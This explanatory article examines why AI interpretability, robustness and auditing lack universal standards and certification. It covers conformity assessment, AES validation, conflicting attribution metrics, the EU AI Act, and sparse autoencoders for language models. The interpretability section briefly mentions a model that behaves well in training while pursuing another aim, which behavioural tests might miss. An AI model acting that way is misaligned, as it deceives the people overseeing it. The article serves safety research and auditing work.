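# Why there are no universal technical standards or certification for AI interpretability, auditing and robustness

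## What a technical standard and a certificate must contain

Interpretability, robustness and auditing come up in most proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI). Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model produces its outputs. Robustness is how stable a stated aspect of performance, such as accuracy, remains under a stated set of changes to the input or environment. An audit assesses a system or organisation against stated criteria and reports a finding. Standards bodies have published many documents that address all three, but none gives a test and a pass mark that hold for every kind of AI system in every sector and country. Knowing what standards and certificates consist of in fields where they work helps explain why. Most of the vocabulary of standards and certification comes from manufactured goods and is older than modern AI.

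### The vocabulary of conformity

A technical standard is a document that a recognised body has agreed and published, and that sets requirements or test methods others can apply. Two of the best-known bodies, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), issue many standards jointly. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes the formal definition from an ISO/IEC guide, which also requires consensus and "common and repeated use". Under this definition, a company's in-house test or a benchmark from a research paper is not a standard, however good it is.

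A standard can prescribe a design or a performance. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a water pipe. A design standard might require copper of a given gauge and diameter, which rules out stainless steel however well it would work. A performance standard sets the pressure that the pipe must withstand and a test method, and leaves the material to the manufacturer. They recommend performance standards where possible, because these leave room for new ideas. But a performance standard depends on its test method. If nobody could measure the pressure at which a pipe bursts, nobody could tell whether the pipe met the standard.

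Standards also differ in what they apply to. A product standard sets requirements for a thing, such as a pipe. A process standard sets requirements for how people carry out an activity, such as welding the pipe's joints. A management-system standard covers how an organisation runs its processes. ISO 9001 does this for quality management, and ISO/IEC 42001 does it for AI. Standards for persons set out the competence a job requires, as in an examination for food-safety workers that Carnahan and Phelps mention. People can easily mistake one kind of certificate for another. An ISO 9001 certificate shows that a pipe maker manages quality in an orderly way, but it doesn't show whether any given pipe will burst.

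Conformity assessment is any procedure that shows whether something meets stated requirements. The first step is to collect evidence by testing (measuring characteristics according to a fixed procedure), inspection (examining the thing, often with professional judgement) or audit. A test report only supplies evidence. Someone must still review the evidence, decide whether the requirements are met and issue a statement, called an attestation. In many schemes the assessor later checks that the statement still holds, which is called surveillance.

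A declaration differs from a certificate in who signs it. The maker signs a supplier's declaration of conformity, which Carnahan and Phelps consider suitable where the risk is low, or where penalties and recalls can deal with false claims. An independent body signs a certificate, which states in writing that a product, process, organisation or person meets a standard. Under ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the current edition of the international vocabulary, an internal audit still counts as the maker's own if the maker hires an outside consultant to do it but controls the work. A customer's assessment of its supplier does not count as independent either, because the customer has an interest in the outcome as a user.

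Testing laboratories and certifiers must also be checked. Accreditation bodies assess them against standards for such organizations, such as ISO/IEC 17025 for testing laboratories, and formally recognize the competent ones, which is called accreditation. No higher body accredits the accreditation bodies, so they declare their own conformity with the standard that governs them, and some also assess one another.

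### Five ingredients of a certifiable property

A certificate is useful if others can rely on it without repeating the assessment. No single standard lists all the conditions for this, but five follow from the definitions above and ordinary measurement practice: a measurand (the quantity to be measured), a test method that different laboratories can repeat with the same result, an acceptance threshold, a fixed object of assessment, and a competent independent assessor.

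The measurand is the exact quantity a test is meant to measure. The internal pressure at which a pipe of a given diameter bursts at a given temperature is a measurand, but "strength" is too vague to be one. Two people who both say they are testing strength may be measuring different quantities, in which case more careful laboratory work will not make their results agree.

Metrologists (specialists in measurement) distinguish two kinds of agreement between a test method's results. Repeatability is agreement when the same people repeat the same procedure on the same equipment in the same place within a short time. AgroParisTech's *Repeatability/Reproducibility* defines reproducibility as agreement when the place, people and equipment change. A certificate needs a reproducible test method, and good repeatability can hide a lack of reproducibility.

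As an invented example, suppose a system's true score is 92 and the pass mark is 90. Repeated runs in one laboratory scatter around that laboratory's own average with a standard deviation of 1, so its results look consistent to its own staff. The averages of different laboratories scatter around 92 with a standard deviation of 3, because each laboratory made its own choices where the method was vague. If the two sources of scatter are independent, their variances add, so for a buyer who does not know which laboratory ran the test, the score has a standard deviation of √(1² + 3²), or about 3.2. If the scatter follows a normal distribution, the system fails about 2% of runs at a laboratory whose average is exactly right, but about 26% of runs at laboratories picked at random.

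Bisconti and Galisai (2026) observe in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* that standardisation assumes stable methods that independent parties can apply with consistent results. Such methods are harder to provide for AI because many models give different outputs on identical inputs. They propose requiring measured properties, such as an error rate, to stay within defined limits, rather than requiring identical outputs. That seems workable, though someone has to choose the limits.

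The acceptance threshold is the value of a measurement at which a system passes or fails. Nobody can set it by measurement alone, because someone has to decide how much risk is tolerable for each use. Bisconti and Galisai give the example of a miss rate that would be acceptable in content moderation but not in a tool that supports medical diagnosis.

The object of assessment must stay fixed or change only in ways the certificate allows. A sample of pipes can represent a batch as long as the factory keeps making the same pipe, and surveillance detects when it doesn't. Version numbers serve the same purpose for software. AI developers update their models often, and the data a model receives in use drifts even when the model doesn't change, so Bisconti and Galisai want standards to define which changes require a new assessment.

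Finally, the assessor needs to be independent of the maker and competent in the test method. An accreditation body can check a laboratory's competence only if there is a settled way to carry out the test.

Much real certification lacks some of these ingredients. The ISO/IEC vocabulary allows general as well as detailed requirements, and lets inspectors use professional judgement when assessing the general ones. Many ISO 9001 certificates have been issued without any measurand for product quality. But a missing ingredient changes what a certificate is evidence of. Without a measurand and a threshold, the reader is relying on the assessor's judgement or the maker's procedures rather than on a measured property of the system.

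### A case with all five: validating a cipher

NIST's *Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (2001) specifies a method for scrambling data. The method uses a secret key and a fixed series of operations to turn one block of 128 bits into another. Each combination of block and key has exactly one correct result. In the standard's worked example, the input begins 32 43 f6 a8, the key begins 2b 7e 15 16, and the output must begin 39 25 84 1d. The example also gives the intermediate values for each of the ten rounds of scrambling, so a programmer who gets a different answer can find the step that went wrong.

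A company that builds the AES cipher into a chip or a program can apply for validation under NIST's *Cryptographic Algorithm Validation Program*. The simplest check is a known-answer test, in which the laboratory feeds in fixed inputs and compares the outputs with the only correct ones. NIST publishes such inputs and answers for anyone to try, but NIST's *CAVP Testing* says that an informal run does not replace validation. A few examples would not be a thorough test either. Microsoft's *AES test vectors*, by an engineer who was speeding up the cipher for Windows Vista, notes that the standard itself offered only one or two values for each key length.

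The validation programme therefore goes much further. A NIST server now generates inputs to match what each implementation can do, the implementation computes the outputs, and the server checks them. *ACVP Symmetric Block Cipher Algorithm JSON Specification* (Celi, 2019), a NIST draft, describes one test that runs a chain of 1,000 encryptions under each of 100 keys. Each output becomes the next input, and the chain continues when the key changes, so an early mistake alters every later result.

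All five ingredients are present. The measurand is agreement between the implementation's output and the output the standard specifies. The calculation is deterministic, so two laboratories using the same inputs should get the same result. The threshold is not open to debate, because an output is either right or wrong. NIST's public list fixes the object by naming the vendor, the implementation, its operating environment and the date of validation. Only accredited laboratories can use the server that leads to a certificate. NIST needs only the outputs, so it never receives the implementation.

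The certificate covers very little, though. Celi lists requirements that the tests leave out, such as padding data that does not fill a whole block and generating the starting values that most uses of the cipher need. Validating the algorithm does not validate the larger product, or module, that contains it. In the original text of the standard, NIST also cautioned federal employees in 2001 that security depends on many factors besides correct implementation. The certificate establishes that the product computes AES correctly. Whether AES is a good cipher is a separate question, which NIST addressed by calling for public candidates in 1997 and reviews every five years. Cryptographers could separate the two questions because they had an exact specification of the right answer. Developers usually turn to machine learning where they cannot write such a specification.

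### Where interpretability, robustness and auditing fall short

Set beside the cipher, the three AI notions come out unevenly. Robustness is the closest to having what it needs.

| Ingredient | AES implementation | Interpretability | Robustness | Auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measurand | Settled | Disputed | Settled only once someone states the changes | Disputed |
| Test method that laboratories can repeat | Settled | Disputed | Settled for some narrow tests | Disputed |
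| Acceptance threshold | Settled | None agreed | Differs by use | Depends on the criteria |
| Fixed object | Settled | Disputed for models that change | Disputed for models that change | Disputed: model, system or organisation |
| Competent independent assessor | Settled | Disputed | Possible for narrow tests | Disputed: qualifications and access |

### Three senses of "universal"

People who ask for a universal standard may want any of three things, and a standard can deliver one without the others.

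A standard may be universal across kinds of system, so that the same test works for a credit-scoring formula, an image classifier and a large language model. AES validation achieves this within its narrow domain, where the same tests apply to software and hardware.

Bisconti and Galisai argue that horizontal standards, which cover all uses of AI, can require risk management, documentation and families of tests, but cannot set performance thresholds that make sense in every sector. They would leave the thresholds to sector-specific profiles, each covering a single field such as aviation and built on the shared test methods.

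A standard may also hold across countries, which requires them to agree on the document and accept each other's certificates. World Trade Organization rules encourage members to accept foreign assessment results, but only where the importing country is satisfied that they give equivalent assurance. Management-system standards work well across countries and sectors, largely because they set no threshold for what a product must do.

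### The EU AI Act and the presumption of conformity

The European Union's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, depends on such standards more than any other law. It sets duties for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, in areas including risk management, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. Bisconti and Galisai note that the Act states these duties as outcomes and processes rather than as design instructions. Without standards, each provider would have to devise its own way to prove compliance, and each assessor would have to judge that proof without shared criteria.

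Harmonised standards are meant to fill the gap. These are European standards that the European Commission requests in support of an EU law. The Commission specifies which legal provisions need support, and the European standards organisations (CEN and CENELEC for the AI Act) draft the standard. An annex maps each clause of the standard to the legal requirement it serves. The Commission then reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

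Citation gives the standard legal force. Anyone who follows it then has a presumption of conformity, which means that their system is legally assumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. According to the European Commission, this shifts the burden of proof to public authorities, which must show that the system does not conform. Authorities can therefore rebut the presumption, and it applies only to what the annex covers. A provider may also use its own method instead of the standard and justify it point by point. The standards are written for both routes of assessment in EU product law: internal control by the provider, and assessment by a notified body, an organisation that a member state designates for third-party conformity assessment.

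The Commission asked for standards in ten areas, including robustness and conformity assessment. Interpretability is not named, and the closest areas are transparency towards users and human oversight. Existing international standards cannot always be used instead. The Commission found that the aims and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 do not match the quality management system that the Act requires, and requested a new standard for that purpose. As of May 2026, it described the standards for high-risk systems as still in development, so providers had no presumption of conformity to rely on.

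## Explanations of single decisions and why their metrics disagree

Of the three notions, interpretability has the least settled measurand, partly because the word covers several properties.

### Interpretability, explainability and transparency

A system can have interpretability, explainability or transparency without the other two, although people often treat the terms as synonyms. Interpretability is about understanding the model. Explainability usually means that someone can get reasons for an output in a form they can use. Often a separate program produces these reasons after the model has answered, and researchers call such explanations post hoc.

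"Transparency" can mean that people can follow a model's workings or that its provider discloses information about it. A provider can disclose a great deal about a model that nobody can follow. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, uses the first meaning and treats transparency and post-hoc explanation as competing notions of what makes a model interpretable. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2019) summarises two forms of this kind of transparency: simulatability, which concerns the model as a whole, and decomposability, which requires an intuitive explanation for every input, parameter and calculation. Laws and standards more often use the second meaning, as Article 13 of the AI Act does when it requires providers to give deployers information about a high-risk system.

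Lipton also questions the common belief that linear models are interpretable and deep neural networks are not. A weighted sum with ten thousand terms has a simple form, but nobody can keep all the terms in mind at once.

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, describe three ways to evaluate an explanation. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do the real task. For a diagnostic tool, *Interpretability and Explainability* (2020) suggests asking doctors to make diagnoses with the tool's help and comparing their performance with a reasonable baseline. Human-grounded evaluation gives people a simplified task, which helps when experts are hard to recruit. Functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people and relies on a formal proxy, a quantity a computer can calculate that is supposed to track the quality of an explanation.

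A proxy is an attractive basis for a standard because it is the cheapest option and the easiest for two laboratories to repeat, but someone must first show that it tracks what users need. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) describes Doshi-Velez and Kim's proposal for doing this with a matrix that has real tasks as rows, methods as columns and measured performance in the cells. Researchers could then look for the task properties that call for one kind of explanation rather than another. A standard for explanations would need something like that matrix.

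### One decision with two correct explanations

Most of the work on proxies concerns feature attribution, which explains one output by giving each input a share of the credit. Many attribution methods use the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players, and treat the inputs as the players. The inputs become known one at a time, and each gets credit for the change it makes to the expected output. An input's share is its average credit over all possible orders.

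Applying the rule requires calculating what output to expect when only some inputs are known, and there are two accepted conventions for doing this. The interventional convention keeps the known inputs fixed and draws the unknown ones from the data, ignoring any connection between the two. The conditional convention draws the unknown inputs only from cases that share the known values.

Take a model with two inputs that outputs the first and ignores the second, so f = x1. In the data, x2 always equals x1, and both have a mean of zero. The case to explain is x1 = x2 = 1, where the output is 1.

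| Known inputs | Expected output, interventional | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| x1 only | 1 | 1 |
| x2 only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The conventions differ only when only x2 is known. Under the interventional convention, x1 is still a random draw with mean zero, whereas under the conditional convention, x2 = 1 implies x1 = 1.

If x1 comes first, it raises the expected output from 0 to 1 under both conventions, and x2 then adds nothing. If x2 comes first, it adds 0 and x1 then adds 1 under the interventional convention, while x2 adds 1 and x1 then adds 0 under the conditional convention. Averaging the two orders gives x1 a share of 1 and x2 a share of 0 under the interventional convention, and gives each a share of 0.5 under the conditional convention. Both pairs of shares are correctly calculated and add up to 1, the difference between this output and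 the average output.

Suppose that x2 is a protected trait, such as sex, and x1 is a lawful criterion that coincides with it. An auditor who follows the interventional convention will report that the model does not use the trait, while one who follows the conditional convention will report that the trait accounts for half the score.

Both calculations can be defended. The interventional one fits the fact that the program never reads x2, and *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites earlier work showing that the conditional one can give large shares to completely irrelevant inputs. But the interventional calculation relies on people with x2 = 1 and x1 = −1, who do not exist, and a ban on using the trait would achieve little if it allowed a perfect stand-in.

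More data would not settle the matter. A second model, g = x2, gives the same output as f for every person in the data. Its conditional shares are again 0.5 each, while its interventional shares swap to 0 and 1. Conditional shares therefore cannot distinguish a program that reads the trait from one that doesn't, while interventional shares depend on a difference that never affects a real decision. Which of these counts as "use" is a question of discrimination law, and someone has to answer it before a laboratory can measure use.

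Lenders face a similar choice. A US creditor that refuses a loan must state the "principal reasons", which, under the official interpretation, must accurately describe the factors actually considered. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a procedure that researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed for choosing these reasons. The procedure compares the applicant with an approved reference profile, uses a version of the Shapley value to divide the difference in score among groups of inputs, and names the groups with the largest shares.

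In one example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the risk score by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5, each independently. The Shapley rule splits the joint effect equally, assigning 2 to each factor, so a notice limited to two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed reason. If the figure for credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

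Ranking each factor by what happens when it alone changes does not solve the problem either. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, correcting one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking attributes none of it to either factor. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the setting gives good grounds for some choices, such as using a reference applicant close to the approval threshold, but leaves open how to treat joint effects.

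### How the usual proxies are computed

Most proxies are meant to measure faithfulness, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model actually computes. The most common method is to remove inputs and measure how the output changes. For a deletion curve, an evaluator removes the inputs in order of their attribution, highest first, and records the model's score after each step. The evaluator might remove a pixel by painting it black, or a word by deleting it. If the inputs with the highest attribution are the ones that matter, the score drops quickly and the area under the curve is small. For an insertion curve, the evaluator starts from a blank input and restores the inputs in the same order, so a good explanation gives a fast rise and a large area.

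Two simpler measures apply to a rationale, a set of inputs singled out as important. Sufficiency is how much the model's score drops when only the rationale is kept, and a low value is good. Comprehensiveness is how much the score drops when only the rationale is removed, and a high value is good.

These two metrics can rank explanations in opposite orders, even though they seem to measure the same thing. In an invented example, a model gives the review "good, not bad" a positivity score of 0.9. It also gives 0.9 to "not bad", 0.6 to both "good" and "good, not", and 0.2 to "bad".

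| Rationale | Score with only this word | Score without it | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "good" | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0 |
| "bad" | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

"Good" is the better explanation by sufficiency, and "bad" is the better one by comprehensiveness. Both calculations use the same model scores. They disagree because a rationale can be taken to mean that its words are enough for the verdict, which sufficiency measures, or that the verdict depends on them, which comprehensiveness measures.

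Shanklin and colleagues prove that such reversals can occur between any two of sufficiency, comprehensiveness and a third measure, infidelity. To compute infidelity, an evaluator changes the input by random amounts, uses the attributions to predict how much the score will change, and averages the squared error of the predictions. For the model f = x1, if the random changes always move x1 and x2 together, as they move in the data, both Shapley conventions give shares that predict the change in output perfectly. If the changes move x1 alone by an amount t, the interventional shares still predict perfectly, but the conditional ones predict t/2, which gives an error of t²/4. Infidelity therefore does not settle which convention is right, because the result depends on which changes the evaluator allows, and that is the same choice that separated the two conventions.

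Removing inputs can also mislead because a photograph with black squares is unlike anything in the training data, so a drop in the score may only show that the model handles strange images badly. Hooker and colleagues proposed in 2019 to remove the top-ranked inputs from the training data as well, retrain the model, and measure how much accuracy it loses. This avoids the strange inputs but tests a different model from the one in use. With x1 gone, a retrained model would learn to rely on x2 and lose no accuracy, which would make x1 look unimportant even though the original model uses only x1. An outside auditor who can only query a model also cannot retrain it.

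Measuring stability does not require removing parts of the input. The evaluator makes small changes to an input and checks how much the explanation changes, for instance by taking the largest ratio of the change in the explanation to the change in the input. A method that returned the same explanation for every input would get a perfect stability score even though its explanations would be useless.

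Simulatability tests measure how much better participants who have seen explanations predict a model's outputs on new cases than participants who have seen none. This comes closest to the definition of interpretability, but the result depends on who takes part, how much they already know and how hard the cases are. A laboratory would have to specify all three before another could try to reproduce the result.

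### Early tests of explanation methods

A saliency map is a feature attribution for an image, shown by highlighting the important pixels. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a much weaker requirement than faithfulness. If a map explains what a model has learned, it should change when that learning is destroyed.

In one test they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and compared the maps before and after. In the other they trained a network on data with shuffled labels until it was more than 95% accurate on that data, which it could achieve only by memorising. They then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. Plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, passed, as did GradCAM, which works from the network's last convolutional layer.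 Guided backpropagation and a variant of GradCAM built on it failed because their maps hardly changed however much of the network was random. Those maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes without any training.

Some methods had mixed results. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a neutral baseline to the actual input. Its maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers were randomized. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled, and their rank correlation with the original map fell to zero almost at once when signs were included. Whether the method passed therefore depended on whether the evaluator compared signed or absolute values.

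A map can pass these tests because it depends on the weights and still be wrong about them. Failures may also be less conclusive than they seem. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the weight-randomisation results depend on the distribution of the data. On purpose-built tasks with several objects in an image, guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the check.

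Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Of these, 22 said they almost always applied several explanation methods to the same decision, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed. They cared about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Nearly all of them thought the raw values from different methods were not comparable.

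The researchers turned these concerns into six measures and applied them to six explanation methods, four datasets and eight models. Feature agreement, for example, is the fraction of the top k features that two explanations share, while rank agreement counts only the shared features that hold the same position in both. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data about criminal defendants' risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for some defendants. For a text classifier, rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs.

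On images, agreement between explanation methods depended heavily on the unit being compared. LIME, which fits a simple linear model around one case, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values, had a rank correlation of about 0.90 when the features were large patches of the image. Two gradient methods, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001. Agreement scores can also be high by chance. COMPAS has seven features and the researchers compared the top five, so any two lists must share at least three, and two random lists would share 71% of their features on average. A feature agreement of 0.7 on COMPAS would therefore be no better than chance.

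In a separate online study, about two dozen researchers and practitioners saw pairs of conflicting explanations and chose which to rely on. In 86% of the responses about how they resolve such conflicts, participants described arbitrary rules, such as picking a favourite method, or said they did not know. The sample was small, but it is hard to see what principled rule they could have used. As the Shapley example shows, two methods can disagree because they measure different things, in which case the disagreement does not mean that either is wrong.

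*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree about them, with an adjustable level of disagreement. This could make practitioners' work easier, but agreement would be a risky criterion for certification because two methods can agree and both be wrong.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

Bilodeau and colleagues go further and prove that attribution methods with two properties cannot be relied on for some uses. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the model's average output on a baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input gets the attribution its own function would get alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, the popular family of Shapley-based methods that includes KernelSHAP, have both properties.

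Suppose a user sees only the attribution and wants to know whether raising one input would raise the output, or whether the model reacts to that input at all. Under the theorem, any decision rule the user applies to the attribution has a specificity (how reliably it avoids a false alarm) of at most one minus its sensitivity (how reliably it detects a real effect), so it can do no better than random guessing.

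Suppose a model scores applicants on income alone. Completeness then requires income's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the average score. If the applicant's score is above average, income gets a positive attribution, even if a slightly higher income would lower the score. With more inputs, there are more ways for this to happen. Changing the model only far from the applicant can give the attribution any value, even though the model's behaviour near the applicant stays the same.

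The proof assumes continuous inputs, a baseline that extends beyond inputs close to the applicant's, and a class of models flexible enough to be altered in this way, as ordinary neural networks are. It also concerns the worst case across all models in that class. A defender of SHAP could fairly reply that training does not produce arbitrary models, and that SHAP may be more reliable on real ones.

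Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for a family of simple one-input polynomials, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong for between a quarter and a half of the models. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables and three of images, and tested attribution methods on 20 examples per dataset. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients, LIME and SmoothGrad (an average of gradients over noisy copies of the input) sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images. The experiments used small networks and tested only two specific questions, so they support the theorem for those questions but don't show that attribution is worthless for every purpose.

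Some narrower claims still hold. Attribution correctly recovers the behaviour of linear models, and gradients reliably show whether a model reacts to sufficiently small changes. An auditor can also skip attribution and query the model many times. Suppose the question is whether a 5% change in an input can move the output by more than 1%, for models whose output changes no faster than their inputs. By the paper's formula, if only one input may vary, five random queries detect such an effect about 92% of the time (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92) and never give a false positive. If ten inputs vary together, detecting it more than 90% of the time takes roughly 20,000 queries. This could become a standard test because it has a stated quantity, a stated procedure and a known error rate. But it answers only one question about one neighbourhood of input values, and the number of queries needed grows exponentially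 with the number of inputs.

Correlated inputs cause attribution problems even for much simpler models. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that ordinary attribution fails with a single group of correlated features, and shows that attribution to whole groups can succeed. In the example above, treating x1 and x2 as one group gives the group a share of 1 under both conventions. The conventions then agree, but the protected trait no longer has a separate share.

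### Whether the metrics agree or help users

Later work has not produced a metric that the others can be checked against. *DocXEval* (2026) compares explanation methods for models that read documents as both text and images, and checks whether faithfulness metrics rank the methods alike. One metric correlated moderately with others, at about 0.5 to 0.65, while two correlated with no other metric. Even with a rank correlation of 0.6, two metrics would put about three in ten pairs of methods in opposite order if scores follow a normal distribution.

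Metrics also disagree about explanations that language models write in their own words. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (2026) compares two pass-or-fail metrics of faithfulness on ECQA, a dataset of commonsense questions. The metrics gave opposite results in 48% of cases on average, close to the 50% expected from two coin flips. The rate ranged from 36% to 54% across four models.

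*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that researchers use several metrics and report where they disagree. That is sound advice for research papers, but a certifier has to reach one verdict. Shanklin and colleagues think the disagreement will last, because faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate but doesn't specify what it should assert. They think a developer or auditor should choose a metric based on how the explanation will be used, and defend that choice. If they are right, it is a mistake to look for one metric that serves all uses, but a standard could require a justified choice of metric for each use.

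Testing explanations with users avoids the question of faithfulness, but the results don't carry over well from one task to another. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two controlled studies in which people worked with AI advice. All three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's accuracy at spotting deceptive hotel reviews. Explanations helped little when people judged whether a text was positive or negative, because they added almost no relevant information that people weren't already using. An explanation of the same quality can therefore be useful in one task and redundant in another. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) cites a 2024 survey by Rong and colleagues, which found that user studies often gave inconsistent results on trust, understanding, usability and joint human-AI performance.

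### Models that need no separate explanation

One response is to stop explaining opaque models. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should rest on models people can read directly, such as short lists of rules or point scores. She reasoned that an explanation that matched an opaque model everywhere would make the model unnecessary, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. She also disputed that readable models are generally less accurate on structured data with meaningful inputs. Krishna and colleagues, by contrast, attribute the interest in post-hoc methods to the higher accuracy that complex models often achieve.

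Rudin's answer is strong for a credit score with a dozen inputs, because the model is its own explanation and so faithfulness is no longer in doubt. But an audit still needs a defined quantity to measure. The model f = x1 is as readable as a model can be, yet two auditors could disagree about whether it uses the protected trait. Someone must also decide who needs to understand the model and how many rules that person can follow. Krishna and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which supposedly interpretable models could make people worse at detecting the model's mistakes.

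A requirement to use readable models would be a design standard, like one that prescribes copper pipe. An assessor could check compliance fairly easily if the standard listed the permitted kinds of model and their maximum size. But it would exclude most systems that work with images, speech or free text, because no short list of rules is adequate for those tasks.

### What the standards documents ask for

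Standards bodies have mostly responded with vocabulary and guidance. In September 2025, ISO/IEC (2025) published TS 6254, on the explainability and interpretability of machine-learning models and AI systems. Its stated scope is to describe approaches that can serve different stakeholders' aims and to give guidance on when each applies. It is a technical specification, which ISO uses for subjects not yet ready for a full international standard. One clause, about two pages long, covers how to evaluate the part of a system that produces explanations, and an annex covers concerns and limitations. In the March 2025 draft, the annex's headings included confirmation bias, over-interpretation and excessive persuasion. Neither the scope nor the table of contents indicates a required metric or an acceptance threshold.

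ISO/IEC 12792 treats transparency as disclosure. It is a taxonomy of the information stakeholders may need about an AI system. It helps buyers and suppliers interpret each category the same way, but it does not provide a way to measure whether anyone understands the model.

NIST's four principles of explainable AI, from 2021, come closer to addressing faithfulness. A system should give reasons for its outputs, the intended audience should be able to understand those reasons, the reasons should correctly reflect how the system reached the output, and the system should operate only within the limits of its design and its confidence. The third principle amounts to faithfulness, but NIST set no required metric or pass mark for it.

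IEEE 7001, a standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers on the transparency of autonomous systems, is the closest of the four to a pass-or-fail test. It sets graded levels of transparency for different groups, such as users and accident investigators, and describes what a system must provide at each level. An assessor can confirm that a robot has a function for explaining its last action, but this does not show that the explanation is true, and the levels do not include a numerical threshold for accuracy.

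## Why interpretability of large language models has no agreed test

Feature attribution relates one output to its inputs without examining the computation between them. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain that computation by studying a neural network's internal workings. Most of this work now concerns large language models. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), explains that safety researchers want mechanistic interpretability because people choose how a model learns but not what it learns, and because tests of behaviour may miss a model that behaves well in training while pursuing some other aim.

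### Activations, features and circuits

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a list of numbers. Each layer changes these lists, and the last layer turns them into a prediction of the next token. The numbers at a given point in the model are called activations. In Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google that several of the studies below use, each token has 2,304 activations per layer.

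A single number in the list often responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is the superposition hypothesis, that a model stores more concepts than the list has numbers by giving each concept its own direction, a pattern across the whole list. Researchers call such a direction a feature. If the hypothesis is right, an activation is the sum of a few features, each multiplied by a strength.

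A circuit is a set of model components, and the connections between them, that together carry out a task. One much-studied task is completing the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". A circuit for it might include components that detect that "John" occurs twice and others that copy the remaining name, "Mary".

### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that searches for features automatically. It rewrites an activation x as a sum of a few directions taken from a long list, called a dictionary. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the basic version:

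- Encoder: h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)
- Decoder: x̂ = W_D h + b_D
- Loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The encoder computes a strength for every direction in the dictionary, and the ReLU function sets negative strengths to zero. The decoder multiplies each direction by its strength, then adds the results and a constant, b_D, to get x̂, a reconstruction of the activation. Training minimizes the loss L, which is the reconstruction error plus a sparsity penalty. The penalty is λ times the sum of the strengths, and it pushes most strengths to zero. Researchers call each entry of h a latent, and they hope that each latent matches one feature.

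The loss does not measure meaning, and it can be lower for the wrong dictionary. Karvonen and colleagues mention pigs and mammals as a case where this happens, which can be illustrated with invented numbers. Let m and p be perpendicular directions of length 1. The model represents a pig as m + p and any other mammal as m. A dictionary that contains m and p reconstructs the pig exactly with strengths 1 and 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary that contains m and the combined direction (m + p)/√2 also reconstructs it exactly, but with a single strength of √2, for a penalty of about 1.41λ. The penalty for other mammals is λ with either dictionary. Training therefore favours the second dictionary, in which the "mammal" latent is inactive for pigs. Researchers call this feature absorption. An auditor who used that latent to find every mention of a mammal would miss the mentions of pigs.

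### Scoring a dictionary without the right answer

Nobody has a list of a real language model's true features, so researchers can't score a sparse autoencoder (SAE) by counting how many of them it finds. They rely on proxies instead.

SAEBench collects eight tests for sparse autoencoders (SAEs). Some measure how well the model still predicts text when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation. Others test whether a few latents are enough to detect a known concept, such as a profession, or whether a language model can describe what activates a latent. Others test whether the SAE separates concepts cleanly. In one, researchers edit latents to make the model treat Paris as a city in Japan, then check whether it still gives French as the language spoken there.

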